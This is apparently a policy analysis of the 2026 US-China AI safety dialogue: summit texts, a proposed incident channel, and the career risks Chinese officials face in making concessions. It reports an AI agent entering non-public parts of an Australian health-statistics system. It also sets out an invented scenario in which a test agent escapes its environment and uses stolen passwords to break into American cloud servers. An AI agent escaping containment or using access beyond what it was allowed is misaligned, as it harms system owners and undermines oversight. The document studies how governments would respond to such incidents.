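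| Subject | Risks and benefits related to SI | Risks and benefits related to AI |
| Next exchange | "By" November 2026 | "In" November 2026 |
| Incident channel | Agreed, for SI incidents | Agreed, for AI incidents |

The most obvious difference between the American and Chinese accounts is the name for the technology. The White House said that the two leaders had agreed to use "super intelligence", but the Chinese texts kept "AI". Trump dislikes the word "artificial" because he thinks it suggests that the technology is fake. CCTV News reported that he signed an order on 29 September requiring the American government to use the new term and stop recognising the old one.

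This could cause confusion about what the agreement covers. Researchers usually reserve "superintelligence" for future systems far more capable than humans, whereas the White House uses "super intelligence" for AI in general. An American official who took the term in its older sense might conclude that the incident channel did not yet cover any existing system. The almost identical texts suggest that both governments mean current systems too, so the difference is probably one of vocabulary.

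The texts do not commit either government to testing its models, restricting their release or sharing information about them. They mention risks in general, but not the one Bessent stressed in May, that non-state actors might get hold of powerful models. The two sides may still have discussed it, since Xi spoke of preventing misuse.

Separately from the AI channel, the governments agreed to speed up work on military crisis communications, according to CBS News' *Trump and Xi agree to set up AI safety channel* (2026). CBS reported that the summit produced no major breakthroughs, but analysts thought the new working groups could help keep disputes from escalating. That seems a fair description of the AI results, since the governments had agreed to hold further meetings and create a way to warn each other, which was more than they had managed in Geneva.

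### Bessent's plans for November

Bessent described a fuller agenda on 10 November in a speech to the National Committee on US-China Relations in New York. He expected the two sides to exchange best practices for testing advanced models before release and for "keeping human judgment firmly in command", according to The Straits Times' *US and China should stay clear-eyed on AI cooperation and competition* (2026). He said the coming meeting between Trump and Xi in Shenzhen would advance the dialogue, but warned that the two countries' interests would not always coincide.

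China had not publicly accepted this agenda. EconoTimes' *U.S.-China AI Talks Are Due in November, but Alert Thresholds Remain Unclear* (2026) pointed out that China's summary of the September agreement did not mention testing before release or human authority over important decisions. The omission does not show that China refused, because Xi had himself called for human control and his government publishes little about negotiations in progress. But without China's public acceptance, Bessent's list shows only what Washington hoped to discuss.

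On 16 November, three days before the presidents met, the Commerce Department tightened the restrictions that China had objected to since Geneva. It further limited China's access to advanced AI chips, including chips in data centres abroad where Chinese customers can rent computing power. Bessent said after the summit that Nvidia's second-tier AI chip, the H200, was still the most advanced that China could buy under licence. He added that the Chinese had ordered few because they were trying to build their own.

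### Shenzhen, 19 November 2026

Trump and Xi met for about an hour on the sidelines of the Asia-Pacific leaders' summit. Ng (2026) reported in *Trump, Xi signal closeness in Shenzhen even as trade, tech disputes linger* that they were friendly in public and that Trump said there would never be a problem while the two of them were in charge. George Chen, a consultant who was in Shenzhen that week, told her that farm trade was much easier to advance than AI or chip controls.

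Xi called for the two countries to coordinate on preventing AI security risks and to keep the technology under human control. According to EconoTimes' *Trump Rejects Global AI Rules as Xi Urges U.S.-China Safety Coordination* (2026), the Chinese foreign ministry reported that Trump also called for cooperation on "super intelligence" at the meeting, but its account described no specific safety mechanism. Trump said at the summit that the United States opposed global regulation that could control or stifle AI, though he accepted that the technology had harmful elements and needed careful management.

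He sounded more open to safeguards in an interview with NBC that day. He said he and Xi thought it would be good to have at least minimum guardrails but had not discussed what "minimum" meant, according to BigGo Finance's *US, China Leaders Agree on "Minimum Guardrails" for AI at Third Summit* (2026). The word "agree" in the headline seems too generous, since neither leader had committed to any particular guardrail.

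Since May, Trump has accepted talks, warnings about incidents and the general idea of guardrails, but he has resisted any rule that might slow American companies. His statements are therefore less contradictory than they first appear. The new offer in Shenzhen, if there was one, concerned the armed forces.

Bessent told CNBC on 20 November that the presidents had agreed that humans should be involved in military decisions that use AI, and that AI should not act autonomously in "major military actions". He called this one of the main achievements of the trip, according to AsiaOne's *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says* (2026), a Reuters report. If his account is right, the agreement is much broader than the Lima statement, which covered only nuclear weapons.

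The claim warrants caution because it rests on Bessent's spoken account, and the Chinese foreign ministry's description of the meeting apparently contains nothing so specific. Bessent also described the scope inconsistently, referring at one point to "any military decisions" and at another only to launching a major operation. An agreement on any military decision could affect drones and air defences that have to react within seconds, while one on major operations would change much less, because governments rarely start wars without a human order.

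Human involvement is also a weaker standard than human control. CCTV News said CNN reported in September that American forces had prepared to board a merchant ship after an AI system wrongly identified its cargo as nuclear material. An officer discovered just in time that an analyst had used a chatbot to help write the report. Humans were involved throughout, but they nearly acted on false information.

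Trump and Xi also met Vladimir Putin in Shenzhen that day. The three leaders pledged a dialogue on nuclear risks but set no timetable, according to The Korea Times' *Trump, Xi and Putin release 'peace declaration' from unprecedented summit* (2026). Their officials could use the dialogue to extend the Lima statement to Russia, as Sun had proposed.

### Whether the November round took place

It is unclear whether officials held the AI talks promised for November. As of 17 November, neither government had announced a date for them separate from the Shenzhen summit. Reuters' report of Bessent's remarks after the summit does not mention a separate AI session, and no AI delegation list seems to have become public. The two presidents are the only people known to have discussed AI in Shenzhen.

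Both governments may count the presidents' conversation as the November exchange. Bessent had said beforehand that the Shenzhen meeting would advance the dialogue, and the September texts did not specify who had to attend. But the meeting lasted an hour and also covered trade, farm exports and Iran, which left little time for technical questions, so it would have been a poor substitute for the exchange on model testing that Bessent had described. Officials could also have met without announcing it. The presidents next plan to meet in Miami in mid-December, at the summit of the G20 group of large economies.

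### What is known about the incident channel

Accounts also differ on whether the incident channel is in use. Kevin Rudd, the head of the Asia Society and a former Australian prime minister, said on the early October CCTV programme that he understood it was already operating. But on 10 November Bessent spoke only of an agreement to establish one. Rudd may have had private information, or he may have meant that officials in the two governments knew whom to call.

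By mid-November neither government had said publicly who would staff the channel, which incidents they would have to report or what should happen after an alert. EconoTimes cites Christopher LaRoche's argument in the Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists that, without shared criteria, one government could mistake a technical failure for an attack. An alert might make that mistake more likely if the receiving government did not know what kind of event it described. Kyle Chan of the Brookings Institution suggests starting with limited exchanges of technical information that do not reveal sensitive details.

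Commentators often compare the channel to the "red telephone" between Washington and Moscow, which was actually an encrypted telegraph link. The two governments agreed to it in June 1963, after the Cuban missile crisis, and opened it in August. It connected leaders who controlled their own missiles and would normally know if they had launched one. But private companies develop most advanced AI models, so a government may be among the last to learn that a model has caused harm.

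An incident in Australia shows the difficulty of using the channel. In June 2026 an AI agent from OpenAI, an American company, entered non-public parts of an Australian government health-statistics system. OpenAI discovered this only during a review in August and emailed the Australians on 10 September, CCTV News reported. The company found no evidence that the agent had accessed individual patients' records. If the system had been Chinese, the published terms would not have made clear whether Washington should use the channel. Even with a clear threshold and a full staff, American officials could not have sent a warning before August unless they had found the intrusion themselves.

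## What Chinese officials can concede on AI safety

A Chinese official who uses the incident channel may have to tell Americans that a Chinese AI system has gone badly wrong. Suggesting the channel in Beijing is riskier than suggesting another statement about human control, but safer than suggesting that American inspectors be let into a laboratory. No public source documents what happened to the career of an official who proposed a concession on AI, so any ranking of these risks has to be inferred from party rules, the ministries' duties and cases outside AI.

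### Six possible concessions

The table orders six concessions by the risk to the official who first proposes them, rather than by how much China would give up. The last column is partly guesswork because Beijing has not published who must approve what.

| Concession | How a rival could attack it | Who would probably have to approve it |
|---|---|---|
| Repeat a principle Xi has endorsed | Copying American wording | The lead negotiator |
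| Agree equal and reciprocal procedures | Letting Washington write the definitions | Xi for the outline, a vice-premier for the details |
| Report a Chinese AI incident to Washington | Embarrassing China, leaking secrets | The top leadership, after the security ministries |
| Share test results or access to models | Leaking technology and weaknesses | The internet regulator and the security ministries, sometimes the armed forces |
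| Accept inspection | Giving up sovereignty, letting in spies | Xi, after the armed forces and state security |
| Limit development while US chip controls stand | Surrendering to American pressure | Xi |

Xi said in both Washington and Shenzhen that people must keep control of AI, so an official can repeat this in any meeting, with only a small risk in how he words it. When reporters asked about the American term "super intelligence", the foreign ministry said it respected the term but did not adopt it, according to Wang Zhiyuan's *中美AI具体谈了什么？* (2026), a commentary on the Chinese business site Huxiu. Bessent gave officials another reason for care in May, when he spoke of putting "U.S. best practices and U.S. values" into AI models and rolling them out to the world. Fudan University's *Xi-Trump Meeting Recalibrates China–U.S. AI Competition and Cooperation* (2026) reads this as an ambition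 to write global norms. A Chinese official would find it awkward to support testing models before release as an American value, though he could support it as a Chinese idea.

Equal procedures are fairly safe for a Chinese official to accept, because he can point to what China gets in return. But a symmetrical text can still leave one government in charge. Wang Zhiyuan argues that if one side alone decides which incidents count, that side controls when the channel is used. He notes that American press accounts describe the channel as reserved for serious threats to national security, and that the September agreement does not specify who judges what is serious. A Chinese official could safely propose that the two governments write the threshold together, but he would find an American draft harder to defend.

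Reporting an incident is riskier because the official gives a foreign government facts about a Chinese failure and gets nothing immediate in return. A technical explanation of what went wrong could easily count as a "work secret" under the revised state-secrets law. The official also cannot control what Washington does with a private warning, which might appear in an American press release the next day. After the May summit, the White House announced that Trump and Xi had agreed that Iran cannot have a nuclear weapon and had confirmed a shared goal of denuclearising North Korea. Chinese statements affirmed neither, according to the Arms Control Association's *Trump Claims to Discuss Arms Control in China*.

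Sharing test results can look like leaking even if it is legal. *Renewed US-China AI dialogue serves US security interests* (Chow, 2026) reports former American officials' view that AI safety talks give Washington insight into Beijing's advances and vulnerabilities. This is a good argument for the talks in Washington, but a Chinese security official could cite it against them. Many in Washington are suspicious too. Chinese researchers have argued that nobody can properly assess a model's safety without access to it, which many in Washington hear as pressure for sensitive technology, according to the Asia Society's *A Pragmatic Roadmap for the Bureaucratic Complexities*.

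Washington would also find it hard to reciprocate. A June 2026 US executive order created a classified benchmark for deciding when a model's hacking abilities require special review. A Chinese official who shared his government's thresholds would have trouble showing colleagues what he had obtained in exchange.

This danger is smaller for many Chinese models because they are open-weight. A Chinese institute that shares its test results on such a model reveals little, since Americans can run the same tests themselves. The risk to an official comes mainly from sharing results on unreleased or military models, or weaknesses that the developer has not yet fixed.

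Inspection would expose staff, equipment and unreleased models to foreigners, and the Ministry of State Security, which warns the public about foreign spies, would have to approve it. China ratified the Chemical Weapons Convention in 1997 and has let inspectors visit its chemical plants, but those inspectors work for an international organisation under rules that bind every member. An official would find it much harder to defend admitting inspectors sent by Washington.

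An official who proposed limits on Chinese models while Washington restricts chips would seem to be helping the Americans keep China behind. In the public opinion experiments, this kind of concession was also the hardest to justify, because it looks like yielding to American pressure. Nobody below Xi could plausibly offer it. If Washington offered chips in return for a limit on both countries, the proposal might become safer than inspection, so the order of the last two rows depends on the American offer.

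### Unanswered calls

The incident channel will work only if someone in Beijing is willing and able to use it, and past crisis calls between the two governments are discouraging. After the aircraft collision of 1 April 2001, the American ambassador, Joseph Prueher, needed almost half a day to find someone to talk to at the foreign ministry, according to the Los Angeles Times' *Talks Nearly Out of Control in Early Hours* (2001). Meanwhile, army commanders and local officials on Hainan had taken control of the American crew.

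It was a Sunday morning, and most senior leaders had reportedly left town to plant trees for Arbor Day, according to ADST's *A U.S.-Chinese Mid-Air Collision and the Letter of Two Sorries* (2016), from an American collection of diplomats' memories. An American diplomat also recalled that the ministry seemed to have no equivalent of the State Department's 24-hour operations centre. Officials were therefore probably not avoiding a dangerous conversation.

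The United States and China had no military hotline in 2001 because they did not agree on one until 2008. Under that agreement, one government requests a call between senior officials, and the other has 48 hours or more to respond. In March 2009, when Chinese ships surrounded an American surveillance vessel in the South China Sea, the Americans called and "it just rang", according to a former Pentagon adviser in Fortune's *U.S. military called China on a crisis hotline* (2023). The two militaries spoke roughly 24 hours later.

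In February 2023, within hours of an American fighter shooting down a Chinese balloon that had crossed the United States, the defence secretary, Lloyd Austin, asked to speak to his Chinese counterpart, Wei Fenghe. The Chinese side refused. China's defence ministry later said that Washington had "not created the proper atmosphere" for a conversation. Wei's refusal was in line with Beijing's position, so it is poor evidence that he was afraid of anyone. Chinese leaders also suspect that Americans use hotlines to avoid the consequences of their own provocations.

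Career fear could more easily explain how lower-ranking Chinese staff behaved. David Sedney, who negotiated the hotline for the Pentagon, said that they answered test calls and thanked the Americans for holiday greetings. If the subject was sensitive, they promised to call back when their leaders were ready, and then nothing happened. But staff with no authority to say anything would have behaved the same way even if they weren't afraid.

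Officials who misjudge how alarmed foreigners are will also be slow to warn them, even if the officials themselves have nothing to fear. In the days before Austin's call, while the balloon was over the United States, Beijing shared information slowly, apparently because it did not think the balloon was a big issue, according to RSIS (2023), a school of international studies in Singapore. An AI incident that looks minor to the laboratory responsible could lead to the same delay.

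Chinese officials have managed crisis communication better at other times. During the 1996 Taiwan Strait crisis, regular contact between Beijing and Washington helped both sides avoid misjudgements, according to USIP (2019).

In July 2024 China's foreign ministry announced that it was suspending discussion of a second round of routine nuclear arms-control talks with the United States because Washington kept selling arms to Taiwan. The first round had taken place in November 2023. Xi still endorsed the Lima statement on nuclear weapons four months after the suspension, while his arms-control officials were not free to hold ordinary consultations. The suspension looks like bargaining pressure from the top, and it would have happened even if those officials had been braver.

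### Bad news from Wuhan

The best-known case of Chinese officials delaying bad news is the Covid-19 outbreak. On 30 December 2019 Li Wenliang, an eye doctor in Wuhan, warned fellow doctors about a new illness that resembled SARS. Police reprimanded him on 3 January for spreading rumours. The government first told the public on 20 January that the virus was passing between people. A week later Wuhan's mayor, Zhou Xianwang, said on state television that a local official needed authorisation to release such information.

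After the 2003 SARS epidemic, China built an electronic system for hospitals to report new infections directly to the national authorities, so that local officials could not conceal them. Wuhan's officials still kept early cases out of it. National authorities also delayed. The Associated Press later reported that national health officials had privately warned the provinces of a severe threat on 14 January, six days before the public heard.

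In February 2020 the party replaced its secretaries in both Hubei province and Wuhan. Officials can therefore lose their posts for letting a disaster grow as well as for reporting one. In the first days, however, a false alarm brings a prompt penalty, while silence may bring none, since most alarms come to nothing. An engineer with a misbehaving AI agent would be in much the same position, though this is only an analogy. Doctors in Wuhan also faced scientific uncertainty, and some of the delay would have occurred in any country.

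### Arms-control diplomats who became more cooperative

In *Social States* (2008), Alastair Iain Johnston found a more encouraging pattern in Chinese participation in international security bodies between 1980 and 2000, including the Conference on Disarmament in Geneva. He concluded that Chinese diplomats and experts became more cooperative partly because, by taking part, they learned the vocabulary, came to care about their standing among other delegations, and in some cases changed their minds.

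China's signing of the Comprehensive Nuclear Test Ban Treaty in 1996 is the example most relevant to AI. By then China had carried out 45 nuclear tests and the United States more than 1,000, so China agreed to a limit that left it well behind in test data. This is the same general kind of concession as the one in the last row of the table. Johnston attributes it largely to concern for China's image, since the treaty had wide support and refusing would have isolated Beijing.

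Leading China's delegation in the test-ban talks did not hurt Sha Zukang's career. He became the first head of the foreign ministry's arms-control department and later a United Nations under-secretary-general. He was also famously rude in public. In 2006 he told the BBC that the United States should "shut up" about China's military spending.

Sha's career is evidence against the claim that the Chinese system always punishes officials who help limit Chinese power. But he had the leadership's approval, he worked before Xi took power, and nearly every other government wanted the treaty. Chinese AI officials have had far fewer meetings with Americans than the arms-control diplomats had over two decades. If Johnston is right, the number of meetings matters in itself, and replacing the delegation each time, as both governments did after Geneva, loses some of the benefit of earlier meetings.

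### An incident at a Chinese laboratory

In this invented scenario, an AI agent under test at a private laboratory in Hangzhou escapes its test environment on a Friday night and uses stolen passwords to enter an American cloud company's servers. The institutions in the scenario and their responsibilities are real.

The engineer on call sees strange traffic at two in the morning. She set up the test, so reporting the traffic would mean reporting her own mistake, and she does not yet know that the problem is serious. She may spend the weekend looking for a harmless explanation.

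Her manager needs the internet regulator's permission to offer the company's models to the public, so he will want to know the cause before he tells the regulator anything. Rules in force since November 2025 give most companies no more than four hours to report a serious cybersecurity incident, but he first has to decide whether this one is serious.

The provincial regulator was supposed to supervise the laboratory, so its director shares the blame and has a reason to wait until he can report that the problem is under control. This part of the story most resembles Wuhan.

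The report could go to several authorities in Beijing. The internet regulator oversees algorithms and data, the Ministry of Public Security handles cybercrime, and the industry ministry sets technical standards. The Ministry of State Security would probably ask whether foreigners had caused the escape and whether the technical details were secret. If the laboratory also worked for the armed forces, they would want a say too. Each could delay the warning by asking for more information without looking negligent.

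Somebody then has to ask Xi, or a person close to him, whether to tell Washington. The Asia Society suggests that the quickest way to reach Xi may be through Cai Qi, his chief of staff, who sits on the party commission above the internet regulator. A report through another ministry could take longer. Whoever makes the report has to give Xi bad news and make an awkward request.

Finally, an official sends the warning through the incident channel. The Americans will immediately ask whether the agent is still running and what it has copied. If the official is authorized only to read an approved text, he will have to get permission before answering, much as the hotline staff did in Sedney's account.

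If each of these six people passes the report on promptly nine times out of ten, the chance that none of them delays it is 0.9 to the sixth power, or about 53 per cent. With only three people in the chain, it would be 73 per cent, even if each person were no more likely to act promptly. The two governments could shorten the chain by letting duty officers report only that an incident has occurred in a first alert, without admitting fault. Beijing could also make staying silent riskier for an official's career than raising a false alarm.

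There is no public evidence that Chinese officials have delayed reporting a real AI incident to Washington, and Americans have their own reasons to stay quiet. Wang Zhiyuan notes that the merchant ship American forces nearly boarded this spring after an AI error was Chinese. When the episode became public, the Pentagon declined to comment, and a Chinese foreign ministry spokesman said he was not aware of the matter, which, if true, means Washington had not told his ministry.

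### How political cover widens the room

Officials became freer to discuss the incident channel within days of the September summit. On 22 September the secretary of state, Marco Rubio, called an AI warning line an early-stage idea that was not achievable in the near term, according to Phoenix TV's *鲁比奥：将与中国探讨建设AI预警热线* (2026). Two days later a reporter asked the Chinese foreign ministry whether Beijing had agreed to one, as Bessent had said. The spokesman, Guo Jiakun, would not confirm it and referred the reporter to the "competent department", according to Yicai's *中美是否同意建立关于AI安全的紧急联络热线？外交部回应* (2026). By 26 September both governments had announced the agreement.

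The timing fits the idea that Chinese officials need Xi's visible endorsement before they will commit themselves. It also fits a simpler explanation, that both governments were saving the announcement for their leaders. That would explain why Rubio, who doesn't answer to Xi, was as cautious as Guo.

Xi's general statements on AI also give officials some cover. He told a Politburo study session in April 2025 that AI brought unprecedented risks as well as opportunities, and called for systems to monitor the technology, warn of risks and respond to emergencies. An official who proposes better incident reporting inside China can quote him almost word for word. The statement gives less cover to an official who wants to send those reports to Americans, because Xi was talking about China's own systems.

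Chinese technical bodies have gone into more detail. In September 2024, under the guidance of the internet regulator, the country's cybersecurity standards committee and its computer emergency centre issued an AI Safety Governance Framework. They issued a second version a year later. Version 2.0 covers loss of control over AI systems and their misuse for cyberattacks and for chemical, biological and nuclear weapons, and it sets out a way to grade risks. The Asia Society calls it the closest thing China has to an official list of the risks from advanced AI.

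China's framework lets a nervous official discuss an American concern in Chinese terms. If Washington proposes talks on AI systems that escape human control, he can reply that the framework already lists this danger, and nobody can accuse him of importing an American obsession. The framework may be particularly useful for agreeing on a threshold for the incident channel, since both sides could start from its risk grades. But it does not authorise anyone to share an incident report or a model with foreigners.

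Choosing finance and trade officials to lead the talks may also help. He Lifeng sits on the Politburo and already manages the trade negotiations, so he can take a proposal closer to Xi than an ordinary ambassador could. *The US has proposed an AI incident alert system to China* (Stanciuc, 2026) reported that Li Chenggang, the trade negotiator whom Bessent once called "unhinged", joined He Lifeng in New York and described the talks as "not bad". Officials who negotiate tariff cuts are used to defending concessions by pointing to what they got in return. They are also under less pressure than diplomats to sound tough in public.

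No one has shown that any of this makes them more flexible on AI. Beijing may have chosen He simply because Washington chose Bessent. The commerce ministry's freedom is also limited, because the state planning agency and other higher-ranking bodies can step in when a case involves strategic technology. And in a trade negotiation, China will expect something in return for every safety measure, including measures it might otherwise adopt on its own.

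### Other explanations for Chinese caution

China may refuse concessions on AI safety simply because they would be bad for China. A country that is behind in AI and catching up has little reason to accept limits that would keep it behind. According to Fudan University, which cites Stanford's AI Index, the best American model in March 2026 was only 2.7 per cent ahead of the best Chinese one on a test in which users compare answers. Leaders who think they can close such a gap would refuse a freeze even if officials' careers were not at stake.

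Chip controls give Beijing a further reason to wait. Greer kept them out of the New York talks, although China had sought to reopen the issue more consistently than any other. For the chips that Washington does allow, American rules from January 2026 require that the US government receive a share of the revenue and that the chips pass through the United States for testing, which has raised Chinese fears of tampering. Fudan University argues that Beijing will not accept such "conditional approval" as a substitute for fair market access. Chinese negotiators may therefore be saving their safety concessions for the "chips for safety" exchange that Singer wants Washington to refuse.

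China's smaller concessions do not seem to depend on US chip controls. Three days after Washington tightened the controls in November, Xi still called for the two countries to coordinate on AI security risks. Bessent said the following day that the agreement on human involvement in military decisions had "nothing to do with competition", AsiaOne reported. Neither statement required China to give up much, so they cannot show what Beijing would want in return for accepting inspections or limits.

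Distrust of verification is also enough to explain much of the caution. Satellite images can show how many missile silos a country has but not what a company is training, and companies treat their code and model weights as trade secrets. Wang Zhiyuan points out that after an incident, the other government has to rely on the party responsible to say how serious it was. A Chinese official could therefore have reasons unrelated to his career to oppose a mutual promise that neither country can check.

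The Asia Society emphasises divisions between ministries more. It describes an "expertise-authority gap", in which power lies with people who do not know how to test advanced models rather than with those who do. China has no single body that specialises in the risks of advanced models and can also direct the police, the industry ministry and the armed forces. Its AI safety association, founded in 2025, is a network of institutes, not a government agency. The foreign ministry lacks the rank, budget and technical staff to make the others follow an agreement.

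Career fear cannot be the only reason governments struggle to produce a competent delegation, because Washington has a similar problem under a very different career system. The Commerce Department's centre for testing AI models relies on voluntary agreements with companies. In April 2026 the White House pushed out the centre's new head after four days because he had worked at Anthropic, and in June officials reportedly told it to pause publishing its evaluations.

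Some decisions in China may be Xi's alone. The Asia Society thinks what matters is who can explain advanced AI to him and influence his judgement, and many of these people may rarely meet an American. If the decision is Xi's, a negotiator may say little because he has no authority to decide, rather than out of caution.

These explanations overlap, and most could be true together. For example, a divided bureaucracy gives more officials who are frightened a chance to object. The next table lists observations that would help to tell the explanations apart.

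| Rival explanation | What would support it | What would point to career fear instead |
|---|---|---|
| Strategic interest | Beijing reports minor incidents freely but refuses anything that slows its models | Officials hide incidents even when a report would cost China almost nothing |
| Export controls | Safety offers improve soon after Washington relaxes chip controls | Offers improve after Xi endorses them, with chip controls unchanged |
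| Distrust of verification | Better technical checks lead to new offers | Officials avoid even one-way warnings, which require no trust in American promises |
| Divided ministries | Reports speed up after Beijing gives one agency the lead | Reports stay slow under one agency until it protects the people who make them |
| Decisions reserved for Xi | Flattering and embarrassing messages wait equally long for his approval | Embarrassing messages take much longer |

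Outsiders could observe only some of this within a few years. The comparison for Xi's decisions would need internal records, and governments rarely relax export controls without changing other policies at the same time. Comparing officials with independent scientists offers a rough check in the meantime. Andrew Yao and Zhang Yaqin, two senior Chinese computer scientists, have signed statements with Western colleagues on red lines for AI, which go further than Chinese officials have gone in public. Scientists may feel safer than officials, but they may also worry more about the technology, and they do not have to carry out what they sign.

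On present evidence, China's interests and the chip controls are enough to explain why it refuses the largest concessions. Xi has his own reasons to reject American inspectors or a one-sided limit on Chinese models, and he would still have those reasons if his subordinates were protected. Officials' fear for their careers probably matters more for incident reports and test results, because sharing these could do China little harm but put the person who shares them at risk. That fear would matter even if Xi sincerely wanted the channel to work, because he may never see a warning that a provincial regulator doesn't pass on.

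The two governments could test this part of the argument before a real emergency by holding an unannounced drill on a Sunday, in which the duty officer has to answer a technical question about an imaginary failure at a Chinese laboratory. If the officer can reply within an hour without consulting a member of the Politburo, the channel has a chance of working. A routine test call would be of little use, since Chinese staff answered those on the military hotline too.
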